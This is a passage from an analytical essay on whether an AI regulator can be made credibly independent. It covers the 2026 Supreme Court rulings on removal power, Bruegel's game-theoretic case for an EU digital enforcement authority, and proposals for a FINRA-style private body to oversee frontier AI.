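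The Supreme Court overruled it in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. President Donald Trump had dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Court held by six votes to three that he was entitled to do so.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, so the officials who use that power are the president's assistants and the president must be able to remove them. He relied on the debates of the first Congress in 1789, which he read as recognising this power of removal, and on the Court's 1926 decision in *Myers v. United States*. The FTC now enforces about 80 statutes, writes binding rules, decides cases itself and sues companies for penalties that can reach billions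 of dollars, all of which Roberts regarded as executive power.

Roberts's argument about democracy is the opposite of Majone's. He argued that if the president controls every executive official, voters know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He added that protecting an agency from the president does not protect it from politics, because the agency tends to become more obedient to Congress. The studies of the FTC and its congressional committees that Majone cited in 1997 support Roberts on this point.

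Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about its consequences. He wrote that policymaking by experts almost always involves trade-offs between competing values, which is close to what Follesdal and Hix had said about European regulation. But Congress had given independent agencies broad powers to make rules and decide cases, perhaps because it expected them to remain independent. The president now controls those powers. Congress could take them back, but the president could veto the bill, so Congress would probably need a two-thirds majority in each house.

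Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the Constitution mentions no general power to dismiss officials and lets Congress set reasonable limits. In her view, the first Congress settled only that presidents could remove officials when the law was silent. Congress had been creating commissions with for-cause protection since 1887, and more than a dozen presidents had accepted them. She added that an agency's other safeguards depend on this protection. A rule that both parties must have seats means little if the president can dismiss everyone from the other party, and the FTC had only two commissioners left, both Republicans.

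Sotomayor's dissent also contains an argument close to Majone's. She cited the congressional debates of 1914, in which supporters of the FTC wanted "a continuous policy" that would not change with each new president. She valued accountability to the president, but also stability and impartiality, and thought elected politicians should decide how to balance them. To show that the FTC was still accountable, she noted that its priorities had shifted between the Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden administrations. Those shifts support her point about accountability, but they also suggest that the protection had not secured much continuity.

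The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Cook* (2026) on the same day, with a different result for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The Court ruled five to four that Cook could stay in office while her case continued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Roberts again wrote for the majority, this time with Justice Brett Kavanaugh and the three dissenters from *Slaughter*.

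The majority held that governors' for-cause protection is constitutional, that courts can review a dismissal, and that a governor must receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them before being dismissed. It did not decide whether the allegations against Cook were true or serious enough to justify removing her. The hearing requirement fits Majone's rule about overruling agencies, since a president can still remove a governor but must give a reason that others can examine.

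Roberts justified the different treatment with history. The First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress created in 1791 and 1816, had influenced the money supply without being under the president's full control. He saw the banks as evidence that the founders wanted to keep monetary policy away from political interference, and the Federal Reserve as their successor. The government had not challenged the protection in this case, but the majority upheld it because leaving the question open would create doubt about a major financial institution. Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected that the Court should not have decided the issue, and saw "serious tension" with *Slaughter*.

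Sotomayor agreed that political interference in monetary policy is dangerous but asked why the same reasoning should not protect other agencies. Majone would have asked whether the policy needs a credible commitment, and Tucker would also have asked whether the legislature can specify the policy's goal and settle the main distributional choices. The Court instead looked for a historical precedent. The Congressional Research Service suggests that future cases may depend on whether an agency has a counterpart from the founding era. Such a counterpart would be hard to find for a regulator of artificial intelligence or any other recent technology.

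## Does the argument apply to an AI regulator?

The columnist Gautam Mukunda made an argument that closely resembles Majone's in *AI has no future without credible regulation* (2026), published four weeks after the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*. AI companies need a lot of capital and plan years ahead. Mukunda wrote that they can plan around strict rules but not around rules that change every four years or at a president's whim, so even bad rules are better for them than unstable ones. He wanted an expert regulator insulated from politics, but thought *Slaughter* had made one practically impossible to build in the United States.

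Mukunda also argued that the industry needs the public's trust. He cited a Pew Research Center finding that about 67 per cent of Americans have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. An AI regulator would therefore have to convince investors that the rules will stay stable, which is Majone's original case, and also convince the public that the government will enforce safety rules even under pressure not to.

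### Promises to investors and to the public

In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on the AI developer Anthropic, which led it to temporarily disable its newest models. Another developer, OpenAI, changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the demands were excessive, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, a Bloomberg report reprinted by Claims Journal.

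Like the power station's owner, the companies had already paid for their investment when the government intervened, but they could use the equipment for something else, since chips can run other models. AI companies have also attracted enormous investment without an independent regulator, which we would not expect from Majone's theory. Unstable rules may still distort what companies invest in, for example by discouraging safety work that pays off only if a rule stays in place after the next election. Even so, the argument about investors is weaker for AI than it was for utilities.

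The promise to the public has the same weakness as the promise not to protect houses on a flood plain. Suppose a government announces that it will block any AI model that fails a safety test, and a company then spends billions on a model that narrowly fails. Blocking the model would destroy the investment and might send customers to a foreign rival, so ministers have reasons to let it through. A company that foresees this will spend less on passing the test.

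The economist Steven Callander, in *Regulating AI* (2025), explains why this temptation might grow. People discover many of a new technology's harms only by using it, so policymakers cannot write the best rules at the start. But as more people use the technology, the industry gains money, employees and public sympathy, and with them political power. By the time policymakers know which rules to write, the industry may be powerful enough to block them.

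One of Callander's remedies is to give the task to an independent agency early. The industry would then need to change the agency's statute, which is hard because most bills need more than a simple majority in the US Senate. He accepts that the industry might capture the agency, but suggests that a new AI agency would be less vulnerable than an old one. His solution is the same as Majone's, though he doesn't describe it as credible commitment. But he was writing before *Slaughter*, and a president can now change an agency's direction by replacing its head, without needing the Senate to amend the statute.

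### Bruegel's enforcement game

Pressure can also come from another government. Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), a policy brief from a Brussels economics think tank, considers whether an independent agency should take over the European Commission's power to enforce three laws. The Digital Markets Act limits the market power of the largest platforms, the Digital Services Act deals with illegal and harmful content, and the AI Act regulates artificial intelligence. The United States has demanded concessions on such rules in trade talks, and the Commission has given way before. In 2021, for example, it suspended work on a digital tax after American threats.

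Bruegel's brief cites Gilardi but not Majone, although its argument matches Majone's warning about a more political Commission. Bruegel admits there is no evidence yet that the Commission has enforced these laws wrongly. But such evidence would be hard to find, because outsiders cannot easily prove that the Commission should have opened a case.

The brief describes the dispute as a game. Suppose that enforcing the rules raises the EU's payoff by 3 and lowers the United States' by 2, and that an American tariff would lower the EU's payoff by 5 and the United States' by 4. These numbers are invented, but they satisfy the brief's assumptions.

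| | US imposes a tariff | US imposes no tariff |
|---|---|---|
| **EU enforces** | EU −2, US −6 | EU 3, US −2 |
| **EU does not enforce** | EU −5, US −4 | EU 0, US 0 |

The EU is 3 better off if it enforces, whatever the United States does, and the United States is 4 better off without a tariff, whatever the EU does. So if neither side can make a believable threat, the EU enforces and there is no tariff.

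Now suppose the United States convinces the EU that it will impose a tariff whenever the EU enforces. The EU then gets −2 if it enforces and 0 if it doesn't, so it gives in. The United States avoids its loss of 2 without bearing the cost of a tariff.

If an independent agency handles enforcement, European politicians can no longer offer leniency in return for lower tariffs. The United States' payoff would be −6 if it imposed the tariff and −2 if it didn't, so it can no longer gain from the threat. Bruegel's *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025) calls this strategy "burning the bridge", since an army that cannot retreat must fight.

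The strategy fails if the United States retaliates anyway, leaving the EU with −2 when it could have had 0 by giving in. If the chance of retaliation is *p*, the EU can expect 3 − 5*p* from having the agency, so the agency is better than giving in only if *p* is below 60 per cent. Bruegel argues that retaliation would be unsustainable because it would gain the United States nothing. But a government might want to frighten other countries or please its own voters. If that were worth more than 4 to the United States, it would impose the tariff even against an agency that could not give in.

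The United States could also demand something that European politicians still control, such as an amendment to the law itself, and the agency would then have to enforce the weaker law. The agency therefore protects the promise only if its mandate is also hard to change.

A foreign government can also pressure individuals. In December 2025 the United States imposed visa restrictions on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner. In January 2026 it threatened Britain with retaliation after Ofcom, the independent communications regulator, began investigating the social network X. Bruegel considers that threat empty because British ministers do not control Ofcom's investigations, but the United States made it despite Ofcom's independence.

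### Who enforces the AI Act?

Bruegel recommends an independent enforcer for the Digital Services Act but not, for now, for the AI Act. An old court ruling limits how much discretion the Commission can delegate, but Bruegel thinks this would be less of an obstacle for the AI Act, which is mainly a product-safety law. Its main objection to an independent enforcer for the AI Act is that the law is still changing. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. Legislators added such rules after ChatGPT's release, and the Commission proposed further amendments in November 2025, before the whole act had taken effect. The staff who enforce the act also help the Commission draft these changes, so moving those staff to a separate agency could make the legislation worse.

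An independent agency could enforce each new version of a changing law, so change alone is not a reason to keep enforcement under political control. The Commission's loss of expertise is a better reason, though it could reduce that loss by consulting the agency or borrowing its staff. Bruegel leaves open the possibility of an independent enforcer once the law is more stable, and the act requires a 2029 review of whether the EU needs such an agency.

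The Commission's AI Office gained its main enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and order companies to reduce risks. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for the most advanced models had only 36 staff. Bruegel estimates that its proposed agency for the Digital Services Act would need 200 to 250 people to supervise 21 online services.

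Recent amendments have also given the Commission more power. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office alone now supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

National authorities supervise most other AI systems, and the act requires them to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". This does not settle how separate they must be from ministers. In *Emerging models of national competent authorities under the EU AI Act*, Parisini and Dervishaj (2025) treated government control and independent bodies as two approaches countries could take. Many governments were also late. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of national contact points had only eight entries for 27 countries (European Parliamentary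 Research Service, 2026). The EU thus explicitly requires national authorities to act independently but leaves the most powerful models to an office inside the Commission, where Majone would expect political pressure to be strongest.

### What remains in the United States

An American regulator can still have expert staff, a narrow mandate and a duty to give reasons, but after *Slaughter* the president can dismiss its head. Days after the decision, the FTC issued a policy statement on AI. Branch (2026) reports in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* that the statement closely follows the Trump administration's AI agenda. The FTC claimed that its founding statute could override some state AI laws, while acknowledging that the statute does not expressly provide for this. The two remaining commissioners, both Republicans, may have agreed with the statement, so its timing doesn't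 prove that the White House dictated it. Either way, a company could reasonably expect the policy to change under the next president.

The administration has preferred voluntary agreements. In September 2026 six companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Such promises may restrain companies that care about their reputations, but they do not bind the government.

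A more ambitious idea is to put the regulator outside government altogether. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry. It regulates American brokers and is supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a similar body for AI, and Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for one. The administration later circulated a draft executive order, but work on it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

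Mark Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) offers the most detailed design. He accepts that any supervising agency will now be under political control, so he relies on the private body's board for independence. Only the board could remove its members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years. Independent members would outnumber those from the industry by two or three, and each new independent member would need majority support from both groups.

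A president could still influence the board through the agency that supervises it, without dismissing anyone. Courts do not let private bodies make binding rules without government approval, so the agency would have to approve each rule. Under Thomas's plan, the agency would also approve the board's budget and write a rule itself if the board failed to act, and it could veto new board members. Thomas would limit the subjects on which the agency could edit rules, let courts settle disputes, and require the agency to give reasons for its interventions. These limits would make interference visible and politically harder, as Majone wanted.

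### Objections to a private regulator

A private board that is insulated from the president may still be influenced by the companies it regulates. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare industry funding to the way banks paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but not for the safety standards. Companies would also have to commit money and access to their models together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

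Thomas would instead fund the body through a levy on companies that sell computing power, with upper and lower limits set in law. These companies would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no single AI developer could threaten to cut off the money. This only partly answers the objection, because some firms, such as Google, both sell computing power and develop AI.

Thomas also expects companies to support enforcement because they want the regulator to examine their rivals. They may do so when a rule costs one company more than another. But if a rule is expensive for all of them, they share an interest in weak enforcement, and the regulator would have to rely on its independent members and the supervising agency.

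Even a board's independent majority may not last. FINRA has asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold a majority on FINRA's board, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The existing public majority dates from an SEC enforcement action against FINRA's predecessor in 1996. An AI body's statute would need to fix the composition of its board to prevent a similar request.

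National security creates a different problem, because a body that tests unreleased models might discover that one can help someone build a biological weapon, and its files would attract foreign spies. Nguyen and colleagues fear that the body could become an unofficial branch of the intelligence services, or else avoid dangerous subjects and leave the government to learn about them from an adversary. They propose a small group with security clearance to advise on tests without writing them, and three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the company, and classified details. Some secrecy seems unavoidable, but it weakens Majone's main method of accountability, because outsiders cannot dispute reasons they are not allowed to read.

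The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubts that a private regulator would stay private. In 1934 Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, with the SEC able to step in if needed. After the exchanges fell short in some areas, Congress gave the SEC much more control in 1975. Cato expects the same to happen with AI, because a private body that could keep a company's model off the market would need close government supervision to satisfy the Constitution. It proposes several specialised testing bodies, each under an existing agency, with the government making any decision to punish a company or block a model. This would ease the constitutional problem but leave the most important decisions with officials whom the president can dismiss.

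A FINRA-style body might therefore do more for investors than for the public. Its board could keep technical rules steady from one president to the next, and companies would have a say in those rules. But the public needs to believe that the body would block a profitable model, and industry influence makes that harder to believe.

### Does AI meet the conditions for delegation?

Tucker's conditions are easier to meet for some AI policies than for others. Most people want to prevent AI from helping someone make a biological weapon, and that goal is unlikely to change after an election. People agree much less about political bias in chatbots or whether federal law should override state law, as the dispute over the FTC's statement suggests. A regulator with a narrow mandate to prevent catastrophes would have a more stable goal than one responsible for AI in general.

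But success at preventing catastrophes is very hard to measure. Suppose the chance of an AI disaster is 2 per cent a year without a regulator and 1 per cent with one. The chance of ten years without a disaster would be about 82 per cent without the regulator and 90 per cent with it, so ten quiet years would be little evidence that the regulator had halved the risk. The regulator would have to rely on tests of the models, and Nguyen and colleagues say there is no settled science of how to assess the most advanced ones. Models soon score so highly on existing tests that the results no longer distinguish between them, and a model can change after it passes.

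The tools for assessing AI systems are also unproven. In the EU, rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to apply in August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* explains that the technical standards companies needed to show compliance were not ready, and the EU has postponed the rules to December 2027 or August 2028. An independent regulator would have had the same problem, because making a regulator independent does not produce the missing standards. Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a company's safety procedures and continuous monitoring instead of a single test result, and acknowledging that early evaluations are provisional.

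Even a narrow safety mandate redistributes money. Delaying a model by a month could cost its developer a great deal and help a rival. Thomas notes that established companies would want a definition of covered developers that suits them. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public will not trust a regulator that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality, and they want the regulator to assess some of these wider effects. But the more such matters a regulator decides, the harder it is to justify making it independent of elected politicians. The regulator could publish evidence on these matters and leave the decisions to the legislature.

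### Committing to rules that must change

Mukunda's claim that bad rules are better than unstable ones is least convincing when the technology is changing quickly. A stable rule might require an expensive test that no longer detects anything dangerous. Companies could plan for the rule, but the public would pay for the test without being protected by it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, studied regulation in three other areas and concluded that AI needs independent institutions with legal backing and enough flexibility to work over the long term.

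Majone's idea of a trustee offers a way to combine commitment with flexibility. The legislature could fix the regulator's purpose and procedures but let it change the technical rules. Companies would then have to accept that a rule may change when new evidence appears, but not merely because a different party has won an election. They could often foresee changes based on new evidence, because they know a lot about their own models.

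In practice the two kinds of change are hard to tell apart, since an official can usually find some evidence for a politically convenient decision. The regulator could reduce this problem by publishing its evidence, announcing ordinary changes in advance and setting an expiry date for emergency restrictions. Requiring it to justify loosening a rule as carefully as tightening one would also better protect the public against industry pressure.

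Who makes the changes also matters. Thomas would initially apply the rules to developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, and later replace this threshold with one based on what a model can do. He would have the government supervisor update the threshold, because companies on the private board might use it to exclude or burden competitors. But that supervisor answers to the president, so a new administration could change which companies the rules cover without changing the independent board.
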